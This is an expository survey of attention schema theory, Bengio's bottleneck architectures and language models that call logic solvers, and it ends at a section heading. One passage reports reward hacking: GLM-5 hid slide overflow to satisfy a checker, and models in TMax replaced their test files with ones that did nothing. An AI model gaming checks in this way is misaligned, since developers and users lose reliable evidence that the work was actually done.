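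All three predictions held, but the evidence is modest. The first two experiments tested each delay on a separate group of only 15 people. The main statistical tests gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce effects at least that large two or three times in a hundred. The timing of the rings might also have disturbed attention directly, besides hiding the spot. The third experiment avoided this problem by sorting trials by what people reported, but whatever made them notice the dot on some trials might also have changed their attention.

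A simpler explanation is that people who see a spot can decide how much attention to give it. Webb and colleagues reply that inhibition of return is automatic and that 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision. This is a good argument against deliberate choice, but some other process could still produce both awareness and steadier attention. The experiments found a link between awareness and control of attention. AST is one explanation of that link, but Webb and colleagues say the results do not prove the theory.

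A brain-imaging study gives the theory mixed support. In *Cortical Networks Involved in Visual Awareness Independently of Visual Attention*, Webb, Igelstrom and colleagues (2016) linked awareness to networks that partly overlap those involved in attention. But they found no significant link in the banks of the intraparietal sulcus, a region traditionally associated with controlling attention. This does not refute AST, because a model could be in a different place from the machinery that uses it. Morales and colleagues questioned whether the study had fully separated awareness from attention, and Graziano replied in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*.

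### Other people, consciousness and machines

Graziano and Webb argue that a model of attention also helps to predict what others will do. In their example, someone on safari should get back in the car if a lion is watching them closely. To work this out, the person needs an idea of what the lion is attending to and what attention usually leads to, and the brain could use the same model for the lion's attention and its own. The experiments with spots and dots do not test this claim, because they measured only people's own attention.

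The theory's most controversial claim is that the schema explains why people believe they have an inner, non-physical experience. The schema represents attention as a power to take hold of things mentally but leaves out the physical mechanism, so people describe something that seems to have no physical basis. One objection is that people say they are conscious because they are. Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, replies that people cannot report something just because it is in their brain. Brains have complex patterns of blood flow, for example, but nobody can describe their own by introspection. People can report only what the brain has encoded as information, which may be a caricature. Graziano makes a good case that reports of experience depend on a model, but he does not show that there is nothing more to experience than the model represents.

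Graziano proposes the same two ingredients for machines, attention and a descriptive model of it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which cites a 2017 paper by Graziano, current language models arguably already have attention. A machine that also had the model might say that it felt its mind focusing on the user's words, and it would be reporting the contents of its schema, as a person does. Engineers can use the idea without accepting this. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates the claim that a model helps to control attention from the further claim that it underlies judgements of awareness, and the first could be true without the second. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about Conant and Ashby's theorem: a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the theorem's sense, yet nobody concludes that it is conscious.

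### How Kautz's schema differs from Graziano's

When Kautz's mouse is deciding how to reach the cheese, its schema contains the symbols Cheese, Go_To(Cheese), Mouse and Maze. In Graziano's theory, the schema would instead represent that the mouse's attention is mainly on the cheese and that a noise outside may soon capture it. Wilterson and Graziano state that the schema of their artificial agent, which tracks a ball, shows only where the agent's attention is and contains no information about the ball.

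| | Graziano's schema | Kautz's schema |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Attention: its location, likely shifts and effects | The things attended to, including goals |
| Form | A rough, constantly updated description | Discrete symbols |
| Main use | Controlling attention | Giving a solver its problem |
| Likely result of an error | Attention wanders or gets stuck | The solver works on the wrong problem |

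Graziano and Webb also describe a larger representation, in which the brain links its model of attention to models of the self and of the apple. A defender of Kautz could cite this representation because it includes the thing attended to. But it represents the apple as a bundle of visual information, which a solver could not use, and attending to an apple is not the same as wanting to reach it.

Turning Graziano's schema into Kautz's would therefore require a decoder to produce symbols, a way to represent goals and the relations between things, and a connection to the solver. It would also require a separate store for the problem, because an accurate model of attention has to change whenever attention does, while the problem must stay the same until the solver finishes. If the mouse turns its attention to the noise, Graziano's schema should update at once, but the solver still needs the map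 of the maze. In Kautz's design, attention determines what enters the schema, but the schema does not help control attention, which is its main purpose in AST.

Kautz's schema is more like the "global workspace" of another theory of consciousness, a selected set of information that the brain makes available to many of its systems at once. Graziano points out in his 2024 paper that when someone sees an apple, the information in this workspace is all about the apple. In Graziano's theory, the schema is an automatic model that supplies information to a separate network for higher thought. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, it is closer to a Type 1 process. It could inform deliberate reasoning, but that reasoning would happen elsewhere.

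Graziano's book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), published a few months before Kautz's lecture, presents the same theory for general readers. It supports Kautz's view that the schema is distinct from attention and that engineers could build such a schema. Kautz added the symbols, the goal trigger and the solver himself, and the experiments on human attention do not test them.

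## Bengio's position: deliberation through a learned vector bottleneck

Yoshua Bengio also starts from the global workspace and wants a network to deliberate about a few selected items at a time, but he would leave those items as vectors. His network has no decoder that produces symbols and no solver that searches over them. It learns to reason by passing small amounts of information through a bottleneck, an intentionally narrow channel between its parts.

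This approach avoids several difficulties in Kautz's design. Nobody has to supply a vocabulary of symbols or write rules for them, and gradient descent can train the whole system at once. The system can also use similarity while it reasons, so the mouse that can't reach the cheese could settle for the hazelnut without a written rule. But it gives up exactness, so Bengio's position depends on how much deliberation can achieve without it.

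### A thought as a few variables

A prior is an assumption that a learning system starts with before it sees any data. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposes one about thoughts: a handful of well-chosen variables is enough to say something useful about the world. He describes a network with two states:

h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1})

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t)

At time t the network receives the observation s_t and updates h_t, a very long vector that summarises all its current information. Attention then picks a few elements of h_t to form c_t, the short "conscious state", or thought. The choice depends on the previous thought, c_{t−1}, and on random noise, z_t, which lets the network explore different thoughts from the same starting point. Bengio uses "conscious" to mean only that the information is available for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour.

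Bengio gives the example of a pile of blocks near the edge of a table. Nobody can predict where each block will land, but it is often easy to tell whether the pile will fall off. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next image devotes most of its computation to predicting where each block will land, and the prior pushes it towards predicting whether the pile will fall off instead.

Another network, the verifier, scores how well an earlier thought fits what has happened since. Bengio points out that this score alone cannot train the attention, because the attention would learn to select whatever is trivially predictable. A mouse, for example, could score well by repeatedly predicting that the walls will stay where they are. He suggests also using the agent's rewards, but leaves open the question of how to train the attention.

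In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) state the assumption more precisely, as a sparse factor graph. A factor is a function that gives a weight to each combination of values of some variables, and multiplying all the factors gives the relative probability of a whole situation. The graph is sparse if each factor involves only a few variables. Their example is the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which lets us make a strong prediction from very little information. By contrast, the values of three pixels in an image seldom determine the value of a fourth.

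Suppose someone is holding a ball over wet ground and wonders whether dropping it would make it muddy. Six yes-or-no variables describe the situation: the hand holds the ball (H), the hand opens (D), the ball lands on the ground (G), it is raining (R), the ground is wet (W), and the ball gets muddy (M). Three factors connect them:

p(H, D, G, R, W, M) = (1/Z) × f₁(H, D, G) × f₂(R, W) × f₃(G, W, M)

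Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that when the hand holds the ball and opens, f₁ gives a weight of 0.99 to the ball landing and 0.01 to it not landing. When a ball lands on wet ground, f₃ gives 0.9 to it getting muddy and 0.1 to it staying clean, and a ball that never lands stays clean. The person can then reason in two steps. Thinking about H, D and G gives a 99% chance that the ball lands. Thinking about G, W and M then gives a 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, chance that it gets muddy. The person doesn't need to think about the rain because they already know that the ground is wet.

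Neither step involves more than three variables, so a narrow bottleneck loses nothing here. Sparsity also gives the network less to learn. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, but 20 factors with three variables each need only 160 weights, eight per factor.

Factors can also apply to new objects. In the slides for Bengio (2021), *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, the dropping factor works for a ball, a phone and an invented object called a "zog". Attention makes this possible because the factor's query can match the key of anything a hand can drop. Goyal and Bengio compare this to passing a value to a function in a computer program. It gives vectors some of the generality of the railway rule, which holds for stations that nobody has built yet. But Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that ordinary attention blends several candidates, and that current networks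 lack discrete types and firm choices between them.

### Modules that compete for the input

*The Consciousness Prior* contains no experiments. One early implementation, *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019), applied its idea to graphs, representing a thought as a few selected points and the links between them. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), by Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, began a more influential line of work. They observe that most things affect each other only occasionally. For example, two balls on a table move independently until they collide. A fully connected network has to learn that most of its connections should be zero.

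Recurrent independent mechanisms, or RIMs, are modules that each have their own state and their own weights. At every time step the network does the following:

1. Each module computes a query from its state and compares it with keys for the current input and for a blank input made of zeros.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the blank input win. The designer fixes the number of winners in advance, for example four out of six.
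3. Each winner updates its state from what it has read. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners use attention a second time, to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones.

A module that had stored the position of the cheese could therefore stay inactive while the mouse passed a long stretch of bare wall, and still supply the position later. Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of memory by showing networks a short string of characters followed by blanks, then asking for the string back. They trained the networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. The RIMs had an error of 0.00, compared with 3.56 for an LSTM (a standard network for sequences) of the same size and 0.54 for a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models.

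In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and were tested on larger images than those in training. On 19 × 19 images, the RIMs got 73% right and the best of the other networks got 54%. On 24 × 24 images, the figures were 38% and 28%. The RIMs got these results with four of their six modules active. With five active, their accuracy on the 19 × 19 images fell to 43%, below all but one of the alternatives. Competition between modules therefore matters, but the designer has to tune how many are active.

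### A workspace that all modules share

RIMs exchange information in pairs. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these exchanges with a small common memory divided into slots. The slots produce queries, the modules produce keys and values, and attention determines which modules write to the memory. Every module then reads from the updated slots. If 1,000 modules communicate in pairs, the network computes a million attention scores. With five slots, it computes 5,000 for writing and 5,000 for reading.

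The workspace implements the consciousness prior's bottleneck in a form that engineers can add to other networks, including transformers. Because all modules read the same few slots, they have to learn a common code. In Goyal and Bengio's example, a module that responds to fire should get the same message whether another module detected the fire by smell or by sight.

The clearest early result on generalisation is a navigation test that Bengio included in the 2021 slides. An agent had to find a goal in four connected rooms, in layouts it had never seen. It succeeded 96% of the time with a workspace, 72% with plain RIMs and 62% with an LSTM. Gains on other tasks varied widely. When a transformer had to track a hidden object through a video, the workspace raised its accuracy only from 70.8% to 71.3%.

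In a task with bouncing balls, the workspace helped a modular network represent each ball in a separate slot. A score for this separation, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.28 without a workspace to 0.92 with five slots, but was only 0.35 with ten slots and 0.15 with two. The drop at ten slots supports limiting the channel, as Goyal and colleagues argue, but the drop at two shows that a channel can also be too narrow. The theory does not specify the best width for a new task.

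### Learning at two speeds

The dropping factor holds for every ball, while the position of a particular ball keeps changing. Goyal and Bengio infer that a network should learn stable things slowly and changeable things quickly. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an agent with five modules, three of them active at a time. Training adjusts only the active modules in a fast loop, and only the weights that control attention in a slow loop that looks at stretches of experience four times as long.

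Madan and colleagues trained the agent in small rooms to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, then tested it in much larger rooms without further training. It succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 19% for an LSTM and 2% for plain RIMs. The RIMs result counts against the earlier work, since the modules did worse than the ordinary network without the new training method. Training an LSTM at two speeds also improved its performance, so the modules don't account for all of the improvement. Performance fell when the attention weights learned quickly and the modules slowly, so it also mattered which parts learned slowly.

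Kautz likens the attention mechanism in this design to an attention schema. The slow weights that produce attention do contain lasting knowledge about it, including which modules suit which inputs and which modules should share information. That might be enough to meet Conant and Ashby's standard, which counts any fixed mapping from states to responses as a model. It falls well short of Graziano's standard because no part of the agent represents where its attention is now or predicts where it will go next.

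Bengio cites Graziano in his 2021 slides to support the idea that attention is an internal action for which the network must learn a policy. A policy determines what the network does, so it is not the descriptive model of attention that Graziano proposes. Liu, Bengio and colleagues later built agents with a separate model of attention, which matches Graziano's theory much more closely.

### Rounding vectors to a codebook

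A network can also send discrete messages that are still vectors. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) does this with a codebook, a list of vectors that the network learns during training and all its modules share. Before one module sends a message to another, the network cuts the message into segments and replaces each segment with the nearest codebook entry.

For example, a module might send the message (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 1.1), split into two segments, using a codebook with the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first segment, (0.9, 0.2), is closest to (1, 0), and the second, (−0.1, 1.1), is closest to (0, 1), so the receiving module gets (1, 0, 0, 1). It would get the same message if the original were slightly different. Three entries and two segments allow nine possible messages, while 30 entries and 15 segments allow about 14 sextillion.

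Rounding creates the same problem for gradient descent as a solver does. Liu and colleagues get around it by calculating the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. They also train the codebook entries and the messages to move closer together. Ignoring the rounding is a reasonable approximation because a rounded message resembles the original. The same approach would not work for Kautz's solver, since a route through a maze doesn't resemble the map.

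In one test, a network predicted the next frame of eight Atari games, starting from different points in the game than in training. Its score, out of 1, rose from 0.14 to 0.30 on *Pong* and from 0.20 to 0.29 on *Alien*. Liu and colleagues report significant improvements in six games, though only five meet the usual threshold of p < 0.05 in their own figures. In a test on pictures of coloured shapes, a transformer's accuracy rose from 76% to 88% on questions about pairs of objects and from 57% to 63% on questions about three objects. It barely changed on questions about single objects, which require little communication between modules.

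The codes resemble symbols in that a program can check exactly whether two of them are the same. But they have no assigned meanings and no rules for combining them, so a solver could not use them. Rounding also discards information, and Liu and colleagues suggest that future systems might combine discrete messages with continuous ones. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) continued the work by letting the network vary how coarsely it rounds.

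### Symbols as an aid to thought

In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), Daniel Silver and Tom Mitchell give symbols a larger role than Bengio does, but not the role Kautz gives them. They argue that symbols help people to think and to explain their thinking, but "are not the foundation" of it. They distinguish the brain's activity for a symbol from its activity for the concept the symbol stands for. When someone reads the word "peach", their brain represents the word first and then the fruit. When someone sees a peach, their brain represents the fruit more directly, and the word may or may not follow.

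Their architecture has a System 1 network, which takes in perceptions and settles into a pattern that represents a concept, and a System 2 network, which settles into a pattern that represents a symbol. Each network's recent output influences the other, and the agent's goals influence both. A hungry agent would recognise the peach more quickly, and naming it would help sharpen the concept. Bengio similarly says in the 2017 paper that learning from sentences could help a network form better concepts, because sentences pick out a few concepts at a time, even though a sentence always leaves out part of the thought.

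Silver and Mitchell's symbols are themselves patterns of activity, and the System 2 network maps one pattern to another. It goes from 7 × 9 to 63 in one step, as a person who knows the multiplication table does. This is a plausible account of how people do 17 × 24, but the small errors of a learned mapping would accumulate over a search of a trillion steps. The architecture is a proposal rather than a trained system, so it has no generalisation result to compare with the others.

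### What happened to the modules

All the test results above date from 2019 to 2021 and come from small networks on small tasks. They show what a bottleneck could add to the networks of that time, but they are little evidence of whether it would help a current one. Leon (2025) writes in *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that brain-inspired designs came to seem less urgent, and even unnecessary, once language models became capable of robust multi-step reasoning in early 2025. Leon still sees them as a source of ideas for making large models cheaper to run and easier to understand.

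The survey describes an analysis of how language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing. The models add a matching "binding ID" vector to the representations of a thing and its attribute. If a story has a red cup and a blue hat, "red" and "cup" share one vector, and "blue" and "hat" share another. The mechanism works across tasks and regardless of word order. This is close to what Goyal and Bengio wanted from attention, but it arose in ordinary transformers through training, without competing modules or a shared workspace. So it supports Bengio's broader claim about reasoning with vectors while weakening the case for a special architecture.

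Leon also covers a result that favours symbols. In the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine, a network controls a small program that stores and combines symbols. The system generalised perfectly to new combinations of commands, but its designers had to define the program's operations in advance, which a learned bottleneck is meant to avoid.

Researchers still use the modules in small systems. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes an agent with several layers of modules that activate only when relevant to the current input. Researchers have also brought codebooks closer to language models. *Codebook Features* (2023) puts a codebook at each hidden layer of a network, mainly so that people can inspect and steer what the network computes.

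It is not known whether any of the leading large models contains RIMs or a shared workspace, since developers seldom publish their complete designs. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", where a small part of the network selects a few of many subnetworks to process each word, which resembles the competition among RIMs. But the experts do not keep their own states from one word to the next or read from each other, so they lack the features that were supposed to support deliberation.

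### Kautz's objection about search

Kautz's main objection to this approach is that nobody has shown that shortened vectors can support fast combinatorial search. The module experiments do not resolve this objection, because copying a string, following balls and opening a door require memory and well-directed attention, but not a search through millions of combinations.

Sparse factors do not make search easy, either. The Pythagorean triples problem is a sparse factor graph. Each number is a variable that can be red or blue, and each triple is a factor over three variables, with a weight of 0 if they all have the same colour and 1 if they don't. These factors are about as simple as factors get, yet the proof took up 200 terabytes. Goyal and Bengio accept that search is hard in general, and call the search for a consistent set of values "computationally intractable".

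Their best reply is that a good thinker rarely searches the whole space, because fast, trained processes suggest a few promising candidates and slow reasoning examines only those. An experienced hiker starts with what she packed last time, rather than considering a million possible rucksacks, then notices that it is too heavy and leaves the hammock at home. Bengio applies the same idea to planning in his 2021 slides. Evaluating every possible plan would take too long, so the agent should practise in imagination, using its model of the world, until it has learned to act well without a search. AlphaGo also relied on learned suggestions, but it kept its explicit search.

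The reply works well when the task is to find a solution that is easy to check. If a network suggested a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, a short program could check it against the triples, regardless of how the network found it. Small recursive networks have since solved difficult puzzles in a roughly similar way, by repeatedly improving an answer held in vectors.

The reply fails when no solution exists. A network could suggest a billion colourings of the numbers up to 7,825, and their failure would not prove that the next one must fail too. Similarly, an airline that wants to know whether any cheaper roster exists needs a method that can rule out the rosters nobody has thought of, which good suggestions cannot do.

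## The language-model position: reasoning in text and calling tools

Proving that no cheaper roster exists takes a solver, but the solver can be outside the network. A language model, a network that learns to continue text, can write the problem in a formal language, have an ordinary program solve it, and read the answer. Kautz himself came to think that this is enough, and argued for it in *Tools Are All You Need*. The August 2024 draft appears in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page lists the paper as a 2025 article in *AI Magazine*.

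### Kautz moves the solver outside

The title plays on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and Kautz means his title literally. He holds that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for "true artificial intelligence". He argues that language models already do Type 1 thinking, in which he includes translation, including from English into logic. Either the model or an external tool could handle Type 2 thinking. Kautz chooses the tool because people have spent two thousand years developing formal languages for reasoning and 70 years on automated theorem proving. A network could in principle carry out a theorem prover's algorithm itself, but he calls that "computationally perverse".

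He tried the idea on GPT-4 with a puzzle about three houses in a row. Alice owns the house with the cat, the dog's house is not next to the cat's, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Using only text, the model first found the correct arrangement, with Alice and the cat on the left, Charles and the bird in the middle, and Bob and the dog on the right. It then considered an arrangement that broke the rules by putting the dog next to the cat, and chose that one.

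Kautz next told the model in a paragraph of English that it could write the word SOLVE followed by a logical formula. When that word appears, a small program runs the formula through a solver called Kissat and adds the result to the model's input. The result is either a list of statements that are true in one solution or a notice that no solution exists. This time the model wrote 33 constraints, and the solver returned the correct arrangement.

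Two other puzzles exposed mistakes in translation. One, about four ambassadors, does not state that each has a different field of expertise. People assume this, but the model left it out. In the other, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne might be either. The puzzle asks whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and if she is married, she is looking at George. The model added the conclusion to the formula as one more constraint, which tests whether the conclusion can be true, not whether it must be. Both questions have the same answer here, so the final reply would have been right and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

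Kautz fixed both problems by adding instructions to the prompt, but each fix covered only one type of puzzle, and a few puzzles are not enough to show how often a model translates correctly. He concludes that researchers need to write prompts systematically for many kinds of reasoning problem. AI companies have since relied more on training.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A reasoning model writes out its working, the chain of thought, before it answers. It learns to do this well largely through reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training became central to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a program can check the answers to many reasoning problems automatically. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026)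 states the aim as a formula:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, y is everything the model writes in response, r is the reward from the checker, and θ stands for the model's weights. E means the average over many problems and attempts, and training adjusts θ to raise it. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

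The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one of four attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

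Because the reward depends only on the outcome, nobody has to write examples of good reasoning. Training can reinforce any habit that leads to more correct answers, including calling a program. It also reinforces wrong steps in attempts that still reach the correct answer, so a high score does not guarantee that the written reasoning is sound or that it shows how the model reached its answer.

Tool calls are part of the same stream of tokens. Nathan Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, describes the process:

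1. The model's input begins with a description of the available tools.
2. Partway through its text, the model writes a call, which contains the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
3. A separate program, the orchestrator, recognises the call and runs the tool.
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model can read, and the model continues writing from there.

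Developers exclude the tool's output from the training loss. The model learns what to write before and after a result without learning to predict the result, and no gradient has to pass through the solver. Kautz had answered the objection about gradients in much the same way. *MInTRL* (2026) describes how researchers have extended such training from single answers to long tasks with many tool calls.

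A language model trained to call tools can have a problem similar to that of the mouse that hits a wall without knowing which item in its schema was wrong. Lambert points out that one reward may have to cover an attempt of 100,000 to a million tokens, which gives very little information about which tool call was the mistake.

### A timetable in sixteen clauses

Suppose an organiser writes: "Ana, Ben and Cleo are giving talks at 9, 10 and 11. Cleo continues Ana's story, so she has to speak right after Ana. Ben is getting a lift from Cleo, so he can speak at 9 only if she speaks at 10." The model creates nine symbols, such as A9 for "Ana speaks at 9", and translates the request into clauses. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. "If B9, then C10" becomes "not B9 or C10".

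| Requirement | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks | A9 or A10 or A11, and the same for Ben and Cleo | 3 |
| No two people speak at once | not A9 or not B9, and the same for every other pair and hour | 9 |
| Cleo speaks right after Ana | not A9 or C10; not A10 or C11; not A11 | 3 |
| Ben speaks at 9 only if Cleo speaks at 10 | not B9 or C10 | 1 |

The organiser never mentioned the second requirement, so the model has to add it, which it failed to do with the ambassadors. It doesn't need a clause to stop anyone from speaking twice, because three people giving at least one talk each already fill the three slots.

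The solver can now work out the consequences of each choice. Ana cannot speak at 11. If she speaks at 10, Cleo must speak at 11, which leaves 9 for Ben. But if Ben speaks at 9, Cleo must speak at 10, when Ana is speaking. So Ana speaks at 9, Cleo at 10 and Ben at 11. The solver returns A9, C10 and B11, and the model reports the timetable in English.

The main risk is in the last row of the table, where the model turns "only if" into a clause. If it reverses the rule, it writes "not C10 or B9", meaning that Ben must speak at 9 if Cleo speaks at 10. Ana then cannot speak at 9, because Cleo would have to follow at 10, which would force Ben into Ana's slot. The only solution is now Ben at 9, Ana at 10 and Cleo at 11. The solver has correctly solved the clauses it was given, but they misstate the problem, and the timetable leaves Ben without a lift. Running the solver again would give the same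 timetable, and a proof that the solver made no error would not change it.

Yanhong Annie Liu, in a position paper in the same volume as Kautz's, calls precise specification the hard problem and concludes that systems led by a language model cannot be trustworthy. She proposes "confirming the question" first, by translating the formal version back into ordinary language and asking the user whether it is right. The organiser would probably notice the error in "If Cleo speaks at 10, Ben has to speak at 9." A fixed program would be the safest translator, since a language model might hide the error. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) makes the related complaint that the usual design sends the computation through a language model, which cannot guarantee correct reasoning, even when the tool is meant to guarantee it.

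Translation has improved a lot, though. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked like proper logic, but one of its statements wrongly represented the date as the thing that did the touching.

### Solvers as everyday tools

By 2026, connecting a language model to a solver had become routine. *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs*, a TU Wien tutorial by Stefan Szeider (2026), demonstrates a system in which the user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna. There are 40,320 possible orders for visiting the other eight. The model writes a few constraints and calls the solver, which returns a route of 1,564 km and confirms that no shorter one exists.

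In this system the model adds or replaces one constraint at a time. A program checks each change before accepting it, and reports the line and column of any error so that the model can correct it. These checks catch badly formed constraints, but they would accept the reversed rule about Ben because it is well formed. A second model can also review the work.

Szeider has also built a simpler agent, CP-Agent, whose only tool runs Python code, including code that calls a solver. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, it solved all 101 problems in the CP-Bench collection. Its instructions on constraint problems are under 50 lines long, and an 800-line version did no better, so the large library of prompts that Kautz expected to need may be unnecessary. In one puzzle, 20-digit numbers were too large for the solver, so the agent rewrote the problem to add them column by column, carrying digits.

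Before the test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 of the reference solutions. The perfect score therefore applies only to requests that were already precise. People who organise real timetables seldom write such precise requests, and when a requirement could reasonably mean two things, better logic can't help the model determine which one they meant.

Training has grown as well. Lambert reports that to train its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can safely run programs. One attempt at a task could include thousands of tool calls. The model took more steps on average as training went on, without being prompted to.

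Checkers can contain the same kind of error as clauses, because both are somebody's translation of what they want. In two projects, the checkers measured exactly what their designers had specified, but models still exploited them. Developers rewarded the language model GLM-5 for slides with the right proportions, and it learned to hide the part of a slide that overflowed. In TMax, models replaced the files that tested their work with ones that did nothing.

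Adding tools can make a system less reliable. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists unstable tool choice, errors that spread from step to step, and brittle interfaces as limits on reliability, especially as tools become more numerous and varied. Szeider found that removing some of his system's tools made it more reliable.

### Neuro-symbolic, or a success for training?

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count a language model that runs code as a neuro-symbolic system. They complain that companies do not always acknowledge the symbolic part, which leads people to credit the network with reasoning that a program did. They also argue that tool-using models still struggle with word problems, because the models lack the common sense to translate them and do not reliably understand their tools. They base that claim on tests from 2023, and CP-Agent's results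 suggest that it is no longer true of the best systems.

A footnote in their paper leaves open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a satisfiability solver. The difference matters for Kautz's purposes. Both execute their instructions exactly, but a solver comes with a correct search method, while an interpreter runs whatever method the model writes. If the model's program skips some timetables by mistake, it may wrongly report that no timetable exists. A Python program that calls a solver, as CP-Agent's do, avoids much of this risk.

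In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He describes part of the program around the model as a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested 12 deep. These rules are certainly symbolic, but they support a different design, in which a symbolic program calls a network. Kautz called this design Symbolic[Neuro]. Tool-using systems combine both designs, since the orchestrator calls the model and the model calls the solver.

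Other researchers think that progress comes from training rather than from adding symbolic parts. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods of search and learning keep beating systems with built-in human knowledge when given enough computing power. He told Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Supporters of this view can point out that tool use is a trained skill, as Lambert calls it, and that Kimi K3 learned to work in more steps through training.

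The two sides disagree less about tools than this suggests. Marc Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reads Sutton's essay as an objection to building human discoveries into AI systems, and sees no conflict with letting a model write and run code. A Python interpreter has no built-in knowledge of timetabling. A satisfiability solver does embody decades of human ingenuity, but about how to search, and Sutton favours search.

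In the timetable example, the translation and the decision to call the solver come from training, while the certainty that no other timetable fits comes from the solver. Performance also depends on the surrounding software. Lambert cites an experiment by the chipmaker Nvidia in which the same model scored 3.8% on a set of programming tasks with one company's software around it and 34.6% with another's. Further training with the unfamiliar software raised the lower score to 26.4%, so much of the apparent lack of ability was a lack of practice with the interface.

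### How much of Kautz's design this covers

Unlike Logic-LM, which called its solver as a fixed step, current language models can determine for themselves whether and when to call a tool, which puts the network in charge, as the brackets in Neuro[Symbolic] require. Most of the other parts have counterparts as well:

| Kautz's design | A language model with tools |
|---|---|
| The attention schema holds symbols | The context holds text, including new symbols such as B9 |
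| A decoder turns vectors into symbols | The model turns its vectors into tokens |
| A goal in the schema starts the solver | A tool call starts the solver |
| The answer returns as text or as marks on the schema | The orchestrator adds the answer to the context |
| The network can stop a slow solver | A time limit or an interrupt command stops it |

The network processes the returned text as it would any other words, much like a little voice in the head. The context also meets both of Evans and Stanovich's conditions for Type 2 reasoning. It stores intermediate results, and it lets the model reason about hypotheticals, since the model can write "suppose Ana speaks at 10" without changing anybody's booking. Szeider notes that the model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so a different model can take over a conversation halfway through by reading it.

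Text also removes two obstacles to building the original design. The model can invent symbols as it needs them, so nobody has to list them in advance, and it can state relations, such as which squares of a maze are next to each other. Recognising a goal is also easier because the user usually states it, whereas an animal or a robot would still have to work out which of its own thoughts were goals.

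The match fails for attention. A transformer's next token depends on everything the network computes, and no threshold turns a heavily weighted concept into a word. While writing the clause about Ben, the model may attend strongly to the organiser's remark about the lift and never mention it. It also has to write "or" even if it has attended little to anything like the concept of "or". The context therefore records what the model wrote, which may differ from what it attended to most.

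A language model also has no separate part that models its attention. In *Tools Are All You Need*, Kautz asks whether a chat system has such a model, and cites its ability to reflect on its own reasoning and earlier statements as evidence that it models itself. He expects sceptics to reply that it is only pretending. A simpler objection is that a system can comment on its earlier statements just by rereading them, and the text records what it wrote but not what it attended to while writing. Training may have produced something like Graziano's schema in the model's weights, but the architecture does not require it.

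This explains how Scaraggi and colleagues could still describe Neuro[Symbolic] as a theoretical ideal in November 2026, when language models were calling solvers every day. The category has many examples if it requires only a network that calls a symbolic program, but still has none if it requires an attention schema. The case for adding a schema then has to rest on what a model of attention would improve.

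## Does a network control its attention better with a model of it?

The first possible benefit of a model of attention is better attention. Since 2021, several groups have built networks with an attention schema in Graziano's sense and compared them with networks that lack one. The schema helped a lot in a small game of catch. The gains in other networks are mostly smaller and less clearly due to the schema. None of the networks has a solver, so this evidence concerns the schema alone.

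### A game of catch

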